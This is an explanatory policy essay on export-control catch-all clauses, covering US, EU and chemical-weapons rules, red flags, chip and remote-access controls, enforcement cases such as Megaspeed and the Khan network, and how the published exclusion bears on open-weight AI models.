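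The definition gives no figure for a "high probability". In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to replace that phrase and add a "reasonable person" standard, which would have judged exporters by what a sensible person in their position would have concluded. The current definition has no such standard, though it comes somewhat closer to one by treating "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge. The test still depends mainly on what the particular exporter was aware of or chose not to learn.

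The standard also applies to each transaction separately, which makes it hard to use for anything sold to a very large public. If a model has 100 million users and one in 100,000 of them wants to break into a hospital's network, the provider can be practically certain that it has about 1,000 such users. Yet the chance that any particular user is one of them is 0.001 percent, far from a high probability. On an ordinary reading, the provider knows that misuse will happen but lacks knowledge, in the legal sense, about any single customer. To have that knowledge, it needs facts that distinguish some customers from the rest.

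Export officials call such facts red flags. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, lists 29 of them. In one example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. In others, a customer doesn't understand what a product does but wants it anyway, or offers cash for a very expensive machine that buyers normally finance, or a freight company is listed as the final destination. Most of these examples involve a poor fit between the buyer and the purchase, or a buyer who avoids the contact that an ordinary customer would want, and none of them proves anything about a weapon.

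Under the guidance, exporters who see no red flag have no duty to verify what a customer tells them, unless the regulations expressly require it. Once a flag appears, they must ask about the end use, end user or destination, and then reconsider everything they have learned. They can proceed with the sale if the answers explain the flag, but if doubts remain, they must drop the sale or give BIS the information and wait.

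BIS forbids exporters from deliberately avoiding knowledge of the end use, which it calls self-blinding. A firm must not, for example, instruct its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the end use, and officials usually treat such a policy as aggravating an offence. A firm still doesn't have to question a customer who raises no suspicion, but what one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge. An AI provider that stopped keeping records to avoid learning about misuse would be doing something close to self-blinding, although one that deleted them to protect customers' privacy would have a better case.

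### When the government knows more than the seller

Exporters complained early on that they could not tell which foreign companies worried the government. According to Nilsson, the Commerce Department created the "informed" process in response. Its main instrument is the is-informed letter, which notifies one company that a particular export now needs a licence.

The legal test in the letter differs from the exporter's. BIS can require a licence if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the item for one of the forbidden purposes or divert it there. It doesn't have to show a high probability, and the exporter doesn't have to agree. Under the nuclear section in the eCFR, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can make the decision. BIS may give notice orally, but it must then give written notice within two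 working days. According to BIS's overview of these clauses, if the goods are already on their way, the exporter must stop and apply for a licence. BIS used a letter of this kind for its June 2026 licence order on two Anthropic models.

The lower threshold also makes it easier for the government to send the letters. According to Milhollin, to block the furnaces in 1990 the government in effect had to declare that Iraq would use them to make atomic bombs, and he expected it to hesitate before saying so about a friendlier country. Citing an unacceptable risk is a milder accusation, but it is harder for a company to dispute because the evidence may be secret.

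A letter doesn't relieve companies that never received one. They must still apply the knowledge standard to their own sales.

### One pump, three situations

Suppose an American company exports a steel pump made for moving milk. The pump falls below every technical threshold on the control list, and the destination country is not under embargo.

A dairy orders two pumps and asks the manufacturer to install them. The order fits the dairy's business, and the dairy is not on any published list of restricted buyers. The seller can accept the dairy's account of what the pumps are for and ship them without a licence.

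A trading company then orders 40 of the same pumps. It has no dairy business, declines installation and is vague about where the pumps will go. The pumps don't fit the buyer's business, which is a red flag, so the seller must now ask what they are for and who will use them. If the trader produces a contract to equip a chain of new dairies, the seller may be able to resolve the doubt and ship. If the trader stays evasive, the seller must refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS and wait. If the seller ships anyway and the pumps turn up in a chemical weapons plant, officials could argue that the seller had knowledge all along.

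Suppose the trader did produce the contract and the seller was satisfied. While the pumps are at sea, BIS sends the seller an is-informed letter requiring a licence for pumps to this trader because of the risk that they will be diverted to chemical weapons. The seller must halt the shipment and either apply for a licence or cancel, however convincing the contract was. The dairy can still buy pumps, and a rival manufacturer that received no letter can still sell to the trader unless its own information amounts to knowledge.

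Only the information about the buyer has changed, so the seller couldn't have learned when to stop from a rating of how easily the pump can be turned to harm.

### The European version

The EU's clauses separate degrees of knowledge more explicitly. Regulation 2021/821 contains several provisions on unlisted items, which Nonproliferation E-Learning's *The development of arms and dual-use export control instruments* describes as applying where an exporter "is aware or has been informed" of certain uses. Article 4 contains the rules on weapons of mass destruction and on military uses in embargoed countries, and it also covers parts for military goods that left the EU illegally. The exporter's duty depends on how the information arrived:

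- An exporter whom the authorities have informed that the items are or may be for such a use needs an authorisation.
- An exporter who is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require an authorisation.
- An exporter who only has grounds to suspect such a use needs an authorisation if the member state has chosen to pass a law to that effect.

An American pump maker who knows about the chemical weapons plant needs a licence at once, while a German one would have to report it and let the authorities decide. The European approach leaves the final decision to the government in more cases, which seems sensible when the exporter knows something suspicious but can't tell how serious it is. But suspicion alone can have different consequences in different member states.

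Article 5 applies the same three levels to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. It ties awareness to the findings of the exporter's own due diligence, so it assumes that the exporter has done some. The purpose test fits AI well, since a government could use a language model to sort through its citizens' messages. But the regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through their data. Whatever its intended use, a general-purpose model would probably fall outside the clause for the same reason that it falls outside the control lists.

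Articles 9 and 10 let member states act on one another's concerns. Under Article 9, a state can control unlisted items for reasons of human rights or public security, including the prevention of terrorism. If it publishes a national list of such items, Article 10 lets another member state require an authorisation for a particular sale of them by informing its own exporter that the items may be intended for a use of concern.

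### Quantity as evidence of intent

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and defines them partly by purpose. Under this approach, known as the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The treaty's lists of chemicals mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Chlorine is not on any of these lists, but it is still a chemical weapon if an army fills shells with it.

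The condition on types and quantities gives inspectors something to measure. In a hypothetical town of 50,000 people, each person uses 200 litres of water a day. If the waterworks adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, it needs 20 kg a day, or about 7.3 tonnes a year. An order for 8 tonnes fits the stated purpose, but a buyer who orders 200 tonnes has to explain the other 192. Because water treatment accounts for only a small part of the larger order, inspectors can question its purpose without direct evidence of the buyer's intent.

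A similar American red flag is a customer ordering enough parts to service 100 military aircraft or vehicles of a certain type when the seller knows that the country has only two of them.

Quantity works as evidence only if the peaceful use has a limit and the harmful use needs more than that. It would not reveal a plot that required only a few cylinders of chlorine, because a waterworks could order them as part of its normal supply. This weakness is worse for AI models, because a software company may send a model millions of innocent requests, while one good answer might be enough for someone planning an attack. The number of requests and the size of the bill are therefore very weak evidence of intent.

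Comparing an amount with its stated purpose, as the treaty does, is more useful than a simple count. A company that says it is testing the security of its own online shop has a limited number of systems to test, so a request to examine the networks of 300 unrelated companies doesn't match its account. The type of help requested can also be inconsistent with the stated purpose. Someone repairing a software flaw needs to know where it is and may need a short demonstration that it is real, but doesn't need code that evades antivirus software and spreads to other machines. A security firm hired to imitate attackers might need code that does both, so the model should ask about a mismatch before deciding whether to refuse.

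Only the provider of a hosted model could make these comparisons. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model takes one identical copy, which works equally well for one request or a billion, so no one could infer a purpose from the quantity downloaded.

### The May 2025 statement on AI training

In May 2025 BIS applied the catch-all clauses to the making of AI models. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out its finding that access to advanced chips for training could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. It names three activities that may need a licence:

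- exporting advanced chips to a company, such as a data centre operator anywhere in the world, that will use them to train models for parties headquartered in those countries;
- changing the use or user of chips that a data centre already has, so that they train models for such parties;
- providing support or services, as a US person, for such training.

The chips were already on the control list, but listed items don't necessarily need a licence for every destination. A data centre in a third country might receive them lawfully and then rent them to a Chinese AI company. The statement addresses that arrangement by looking at the purpose of the rental and where the customer is headquartered.

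A manufacturer sells a chip, a data centre installs it, a customer trains a model on it, and later somebody uses the model, perhaps to cause harm. The statement regulates the supply of chips and services for training because of what the model may eventually do. It creates no licence requirement for the finished weights or for the requests that users send to the model.

Under the statement's introductory sentence, the duty arises when there is knowledge that the model "will be used" for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The three examples mention only knowledge that the training is for a party headquartered in one of the listed countries. The introductory sentence governs the examples, so the better reading is that the duty applies only if the chip seller knows both. The use is difficult to know because the model doesn't exist yet when the chips are sold, and the developer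 of a general-purpose model may not know most of its future uses either. A cautious seller may infer the use from the customer's address, although many Chinese companies train models for shopping or translation.

BIS backed the statement by warning that it may add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies have broken no rule. This threat doesn't depend on the knowledge standard, and it gives data centres a reason to examine their customers. But it doesn't affect a military intelligence unit that downloads a finished open-weight model, because the unit doesn't need anyone to train one for it.

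## Where do catch-all clauses break down?

A catch-all clause works only if someone learns of a harmful use in time to prevent it. In the best-documented failures, the seller did not know where the goods were going, the government was slow to act, or the item was already where nobody could retrieve it.

### Sellers who see only a fragment

The centrifuge parts from Malaysia were part of a much larger order. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, worked through middlemen who bought from separate suppliers in several countries. According to the Malaysian police report, the factory's contract was worth about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.4 million, and the parts left in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police also traced electrical cabinets and voltage regulators for Libya to a Turkish engineer,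 and machines for a Libyan workshop to Spain and Italy.

Each purchase order was believable as an industrial order. An engineer who saw them all together might have recognised an enrichment plant, but only Khan's circle had them all.

Malaysia had no catch-all clause at the time, and passed its first comprehensive export control law only in 2010. Such a clause probably would not have stopped the sale. Under the American guidance on red flags, the factory would have had reason to ask questions, because a trading company in Dubai has little use of its own for 14 types of precision component. But the managers already believed the parts were for oil and gas work, and a forged letter from an oil company would probably have satisfied them.

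Russia's arms industry buys foreign parts on a far larger scale. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of the foreign components it finds in Russian weapons. On 30 September 2026, the database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, listed 6,107 components in 208 weapons, or about 29 per weapon. In mid-August it listed 5,816 in 202 weapons, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. The increase may depend more on how fast Ukrainian analysts examine wreckage than on how fast Russia buys parts.

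In October 2026 Ukraine published a list of 37 foreign parts in Kometa systems, the antennas that help Russian drones and bombs navigate despite jamming. Of these, 28 were made in the United States, according to Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026). *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Russia's ballistic missiles still contain dozens of American and European components.

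These counts don't show how many of the parts were on a control list when their makers sold them. The best indication dates from 2022, when the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research body in London, found 450 kinds of foreign part in 27 Russian weapons and identified at least 80 as subject to US export controls. Up to 370 kinds, about four in five, may therefore have needed no licence.

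Since the invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies have required licences to send many such parts to Russia, whatever their technical level. A manufacturer therefore can't lawfully ship them there, but it can sell them to a distributor, who sells them to a trader in a third country, who sells them on. Each buyer knows less than the last about who made the goods and why, and the manufacturer knows only the first buyer. The clause still applies to anyone in the chain who knows about the military use, but that may only be a trader whom American and European police can't reach.

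The size of a chip order does little to distinguish a missile factory from a civilian buyer. A factory building 1,200 missiles a year with 30 foreign chips in each would need 36,000 chips a year, or 12 reels of 3,000. A washing machine maker might order that many in a week.

Some goods are too ordinary for any seller to question. In November 2026 journalists reported that Russian drones used in attacks on Ukraine had carried SIM cards from the mobile operators Tele2 and Telia, activated in Lithuania in 2024, according to УНН's *Европейские компоненты в российском оружии*. When a shop sells a SIM card over the counter, the exporter is the customer who later takes it abroad, and that customer has no intention of applying for a licence.

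The Ukrainian database comes with recommendations to governments, including a ban on re-exporting designated goods to Russia, checks by banks, and greater liability for negligence. Greater liability for negligence would depart from the American knowledge standard, because a seller could be liable for carelessness. It could also make sellers liable for resales several steps away, which even a careful firm may not be able to detect.

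### What governments fail to see or act on

Since sellers rarely apply for a licence for an unlisted item, officials usually have to find a suspicious sale themselves.

This is hardest when the export is a file. The consultant at the Malaysian factory was Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and investigators later found nuclear weapon designs on his family's computers. Nobody could establish how many other copies existed. Customs officers had searched a ship at Taranto and seized the boxes, but a drawing sent by email doesn't pass through a port, and seizing one copy leaves the others in use.

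For physical goods, governments rely on end-use checks, in which an official visits the foreign buyer to confirm that the item is where it should be and is being used as the buyer said it would be. BIS reported just over 1,500 such checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time. The same year, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that BIS had only one officer for these checks in Southeast Asia and Australasia. That region includes Singapore and Malaysia, two of the main places through which US officials now fear advanced chips reach China.

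Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and a large buyer of Nvidia's AI chips, shows how slowly a case can move even after officials become suspicious. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

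BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. Liang explains in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) that American companies now need a licence to deal with them and should expect a refusal. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say in the rule that a diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed has said that it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

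So BIS could list the company on the basis of a risk, without proof, and it had been looking into that risk since 2024. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it held up the listing for months despite pressure from the Treasury Secretary and others. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause and presents the case as a success for both departments. The criminal investigation may explain some of the delay. But if the reports are right, more inspectors wouldn't have helped much, because the obstacle was a decision in Washington.

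### Differences between countries

In the EU, 27 national authorities apply a single export control regulation, and member states set their own penalties and rules on suspicion. The European Commission can't investigate a suspicious sale itself, so after the report about the SIM cards, it called on member states to investigate.

National lists add to the unevenness. In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for some advanced chipmaking equipment that was not on the EU's common list. Dutch manufacturers had to apply, but manufacturers of comparable equipment elsewhere in the EU did not unless their own governments had imposed a similar requirement. Article 10 allows other member states to follow the Dutch list for a particular sale, but they have to know about the sale and choose to intervene.

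A buyer can take advantage of this without breaking any rule in the country where it shops. It needs only one supplier in a member state whose authorities haven't heard of the buyer. To limit such shopping around, governments share records of the exports they refuse, but a buyer who has never been refused won't appear in them.

### Chips that stay put while the user is elsewhere

The cases so far involve goods that reach the wrong person. With cloud computing, chips can stay where the exporter said they would be while a Chinese company that couldn't have bought them rents them over the internet. An inspector who counted the chips at the data centre wouldn't detect this, because none would be missing.

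For years this was largely legal. BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The May 2025 statement on AI training covered such rentals only when the training was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

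A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes much further. It adds section 744.24 to the EAR, which requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The licence is required even if the exporter knows of no link to weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats large-scale computing power as dangerous in itself, because it can be used to train and run models that support weapons development and cyber-espionage.

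"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals the combined TPP of about 760 H100s.

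Suppose a data centre in Japan has 2,000 H100s and a single customer from a listed country.

- If the customer rents 900 chips, the total is about 14.2 million, and the supply needs a licence.
- If it rents 700, the total is about 11.1 million, and it doesn't.
- If it rents 400 there and 400 at a second site, the total is about 12.6 million, but only if the two are "linked data centres", meaning that they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise each site counts separately and stays well below the threshold.

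The rule also treats a customer as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Exporters and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

Two further provisions apply after the sale. A data centre that bought its chips to serve permitted customers needs a licence to start serving barred ones above the threshold, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS will decide applications case by case.

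Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts to show someone, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them much less of a threat to national security.

Separately, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

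### Can anyone enforce the remote access rule?

Supporters such as John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, see the rule as overdue. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it an important step and said that China had exploited such loopholes for years. The rule has one large practical advantage over controls on goods. The data centre still has the chips, so it can cut off a customer's access the same day it learns the customer is barred.

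But it has to learn that first. The ownership test depends on company records, and a determined customer could rent through a firm that has no formal Chinese parent but is run by someone acting on another company's instructions. Exporters and data centres would then have the same trouble as the seller of dairy pumps dealing with a well-prepared trader.

The threshold leaves some room for companies to split their computing among operators. Training one large model across many unlinked sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, since each site can hold its own copy and answer separate requests. A company could therefore rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and serve many users, and each operator might see only its own share. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up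 sites as key issues for companies to raise in the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

The recommender exemption is also hard to police because it depends on how the customer uses the chips, which can change overnight. A social media company that rents chips to rank videos may also have a language model team that could use the same chips. To tell the difference, the data centre would have to monitor what its customer runs, which cloud providers usually avoid and customers resent.

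Another complaint is that the rule doesn't give the evidence for choosing each country. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, raises this objection and also doubts that more licensing will fix what may be a failure to enforce existing controls. The second point is stronger, given the Megaspeed timeline. A licence requirement lets officials examine a sale before it happens, but someone still has to read the application and check the buyer.

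The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will have to do much of that work under a rule it didn't write. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. This might make the rule harder to apply, though no weaker in law, since exporters will bring their questions about linked data centres to officials who didn't choose the words.

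The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were lawful. A company that rented out chips in 2024 could cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions in its defence. Prosecution would then be difficult unless the government could show some other breach, such as false statements or chips that physically went to China.

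### What the clauses still achieve

Catch-all clauses have stopped dangerous purchases, as with the furnaces for Iraq. In another case, the German firm Optronic wanted to sell aluminium tubes to North Korea. The alloy was not on the control list, but the German authorities suspected that the tubes were for centrifuges and refused permission. In April 2003 the firm shipped about 22 tonnes anyway, with papers naming a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the customer. The authorities had the ship stopped in Egypt and recovered the tubes, and a court sentenced the firm's owner to four years in prison.

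The refusal did not prevent the shipment, but it alerted the officials and made the owner's state of mind easy to prove, since he had been told exactly why he needed a licence. Without the catch-all clause, the sale would have been an ordinary export of metal, and the false papers would have been much harder to present as part of a crime.

The threat of enforcement can also change what companies do before anyone goes to court. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month after Commerce asked for its records, well over a year before the Entity List required this. According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Most of those chips were listed items, so the cases show the value of prosecution more than the value of catch-all clauses. They also don't show how much smuggling went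 undetected.

Rhodium Group has estimated the effect of stricter enforcement of chip controls by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. In its scenario of robust enforcement, the American lead in 2027 is twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030 it ranges from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mainly on how many chips China can make. The scenario combines action against smuggling and remote access with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, so only part of the gain would come from better enforcement. Still, a doubling is a large effect for controls that everyone expects to leak. Such controls can delay a buyer and raise the price it pays even when they don't prevent the purchase.

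### Missing information and lost control

In some of these cases, timely information would have been enough. The Malaysian factory could have refused the order if it had known about Libya, and a data centre can close an account when it discovers who is behind it. In others, the information came too late, because a supplier can do nothing once a weapon design has been copied or a chip is inside a missile. The Optronic tubes could be recovered only because they were still at sea.

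If the reports are accurate, the Megaspeed delay belongs in neither group, because officials had suspicions and the power to act on them. Differences between EU countries can cause either kind of failure, depending on whether one authority's warning reaches another before the goods leave.

The main problem with an open-weight model is that publishing it ends all control over it. Better red flags or more inspectors abroad would therefore do little about weights that are already public, though they might be useful against someone who openly sells a harmful adaptation.

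A hosted model is closer to the rented chips. The provider can refuse further requests, so information that arrives late is still useful, although the provider can't take back an answer that a user has already received. It is hard for the provider to know who is using the model and why, especially when a customer resells access to people the provider has never dealt with.

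## What can export law do once software or weights are published?

An exporter who publishes software loses control of it, and the US government mostly does too. Under a rule called the published exclusion, information and software made available to the public without restriction are largely outside US export control. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone can buy and public websites among the ways to publish. Sending a manuscript, data set or algorithm to a journal's reviewers also counts as publishing if the sender intends to publish it.

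The exclusion covers the act of publishing as well as what is already public. An official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) explains that the EAR don't cover technology "made public by the transaction in question", so a scientist needs no licence to publish new results. Under entry 4E091, the control on model weights that the government never enforced, a developer would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to one company in Brazil, but could have posted the same file publicly without one because, as National Law Review explains, the entry didn't cover published weights.

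The exclusion has both practical and constitutional grounds. Requiring a licence for a journal article would do little good, since any reader could carry the journal abroad. It would also be a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it occurs, and American courts are very suspicious of those.

Some open-weight models may not qualify for the exclusion, because it requires that the public be free to pass the software on, and some developers attach conditions to their downloads. A condition against illegal use probably doesn't disqualify a model, but a ban on sharing copies might.

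BIS has also made exceptions to the rule that published material is exempt. They cover certain encryption software and, since 2020, computer files for making a gun if the files are ready to go straight into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A gunsmithing textbook is still exempt. Model weights are more like the gun file than the textbook, because a computer can run them without anyone understanding them. But the gun file makes one kind of object, while the weights can do thousands of different jobs.

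The gun files also show that an exception achieves little if it comes late. In 2013, people downloaded the plans for a printable pistol about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then had the gun's designer take them down, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

### Encryption

In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition. American companies could export mass-market programs fairly easily only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, which kept exported products weak enough to break. A 40-bit key has 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days using idle computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 64-bit key would have taken about 17 million times as long.

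Officials applied the controls to software but not to print. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained printed source code, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. A few years later, volunteers in Europe scanned printed books of source code for PGP, an email encryption program, and lawfully rebuilt the program.

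Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, that they had no deadline once an application reached the President, and that applicants couldn't ask a court to review the decision. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, although people often cite it as if it were.

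Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but that he would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges could consider what the code does when run, and it sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

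The government mainly argued that it controlled encryption because of what it does. That argument comes from a 1996 presidential order, and BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still contains it. Under the rule, encryption software needs control because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information", whatever ideas it may also convey. Neither case settled whether that is enough to justify requiring a license for publication.

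The US government gave up most of its controls on encryption. From January 2000 people could post encryption source code on the internet if they notified the government. In 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security let companies export mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations without a licence, after a 30-day review.

To qualify for mass-market treatment, a product must be on general sale and easy to install without the supplier's help, and the user must not be able to change its encryption functions easily. The last condition is close to a test of adaptability. An open-weight model would fail an equivalent condition, because anyone with the weights can train them further. But BIS releases public source code from control even though it is just as easy to change, so it evidently decided that publication mattered more than ease of modification.

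Before March 2021, people who published encryption source code had to email its web address, or a copy, to BIS and the National Security Agency (Goodwin 2021). The code remained subject to the EAR until they did, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Goodwin, also a law firm, calls the end of this requirement a "subtle but important win for free speech". Notice is still required for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means secret methods that no standards body has approved. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* advises open-source projects that code on a public website should count as published, but that they may still have to send this notice.

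Officials could use a similar notice for open-weight models to decide which models to test, but it would not let them stop anyone from using one. The notice would be more useful if developers had to send it a month before release, because officials could then test the model and warn the people most at risk. But a compulsory wait would restrict publication, so it would be easier to challenge in court than a requirement to send an email on the day of release.

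### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. Journalists and researchers had reported that European companies were selling spyware to governments, which used it against dissidents.

The drafters defined intrusion software by its function, as software that gets past a device's protections and takes data or runs outside instructions. They controlled the products that generate, operate or deliver it, and the technology for developing it. They left intrusion software itself uncontrolled because controlling it might have turned anyone who travelled with an infected phone into an exporter.

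Suppose a researcher in California finds a flaw in a router made in Taiwan. To convince the manufacturer that the flaw is real, she writes a short program that gets past the router's protections and runs a harmless command. She emails the manufacturer the program and an explanation of how it works. The program fits the definition of intrusion software, and the explanation could count as technology for developing it.

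In May 2015 BIS proposed to require a licence for such exports to every country except Canada. Security researchers objected that this would catch their everyday defensive work. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The researcher could have needed one to explain the flaw to an Indian colleague at the next desk, because the law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the exporting country as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). BIS received more than 260 comments and withdrew the proposal.

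The drafters described the function accurately, but attackers and defenders both need it. A more exact description wouldn't have separated the two uses, because a realistic test of a network's defences has to do what an intruder would do.

In 2017 the Wassenaar members therefore exempted technology that people exchange in order to report a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or to respond to a cyber incident. The American rule of October 2021 went further in this direction. It kept the tools on the control list but created a licence exception that depends mainly on the buyer and the known purpose. For example, an American company that sells a program for testing network defences would face different rules for different customers:

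- It can sell to a private bank in Germany without a licence.
- It generally needs a licence to sell to a police force in the United Arab Emirates, because the buyer is a government body in a country of concern.
- It loses the exception even for the German bank if it knows, or has reason to know, that the bank will use the program on a competitor's network without the owner's permission.

The owner's permission is a better criterion than anything in the technical definition, because permission distinguishes a security test from a break-in, and a seller can ask to see it in writing.

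However, the published exclusion applies to these tools too. Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack programs for testing networks, has a free version that anyone can download. A seller of a similar product may have to consider who its customers are, but both criminals and banks can download the free version without being vetted.

Export rules can also hinder defence in other fields. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules against the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk of them. Testing an AI model for bioweapons risk raises a problem like the router researcher's, because the testers must obtain and discuss the kind of answers they hope to keep from others.

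### After release there is nobody to ask

Officials face the same problem with an open-weight model as they did with the free version of Metasploit. The 2021 rule works because a seller deals with a buyer and can learn something about the sale. When a developer publishes weights, there is no sale, and people may download copies that strangers have posted elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

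The catch-all clauses on weapons don't apply either, because they cover only items subject to the EAR, and published software isn't. BIS therefore can't issue an is-informed letter under those clauses. Even if it knew that a particular laboratory abroad was about to download a published model for weapons work, it couldn't require a licence for the download.

BIS could require developers to get a licence before publishing powerful models by adding an exception to the published exclusion, as it did for gun files. But a licensing officer normally considers an item together with its end use and end user, and anyone could use a published model for any purpose. The officer would have to decide on capability alone, and the 2015 proposal on intrusion software made the mistake of relying on that.

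An article on the national security law site Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their users' identities, destroying the open access that makes the models useful, and would do little about domestic misuse. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, compared the risks and benefits of open weights and advised the government not to restrict them "at this time", according to Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency recommended continued monitoring, and models have become far more capable since then.

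### What the government can still control

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who now works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute, thinks export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. Existing rules and other recent proposals suggest several possible chokepoints.

Before release, the developer still has the only copy, and a government could require safety tests at that point without using export law. Anthropic has proposed mandatory testing for sufficiently powerful models, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale copying of models, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026). The firm finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but notes that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that developers of open models should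 have to reduce foreseeable risks, though it calls a ban on such models a terrible idea. China may take a more direct approach. In July 2026 it was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

Export law could also restrict computing power, because publishing a model doesn't give anyone the chips to run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 13. But the November 2026 rule on remote access starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule could hamper a company that wants to train large models or serve millions of people, but a small group running one copy against one target would be far below the threshold.

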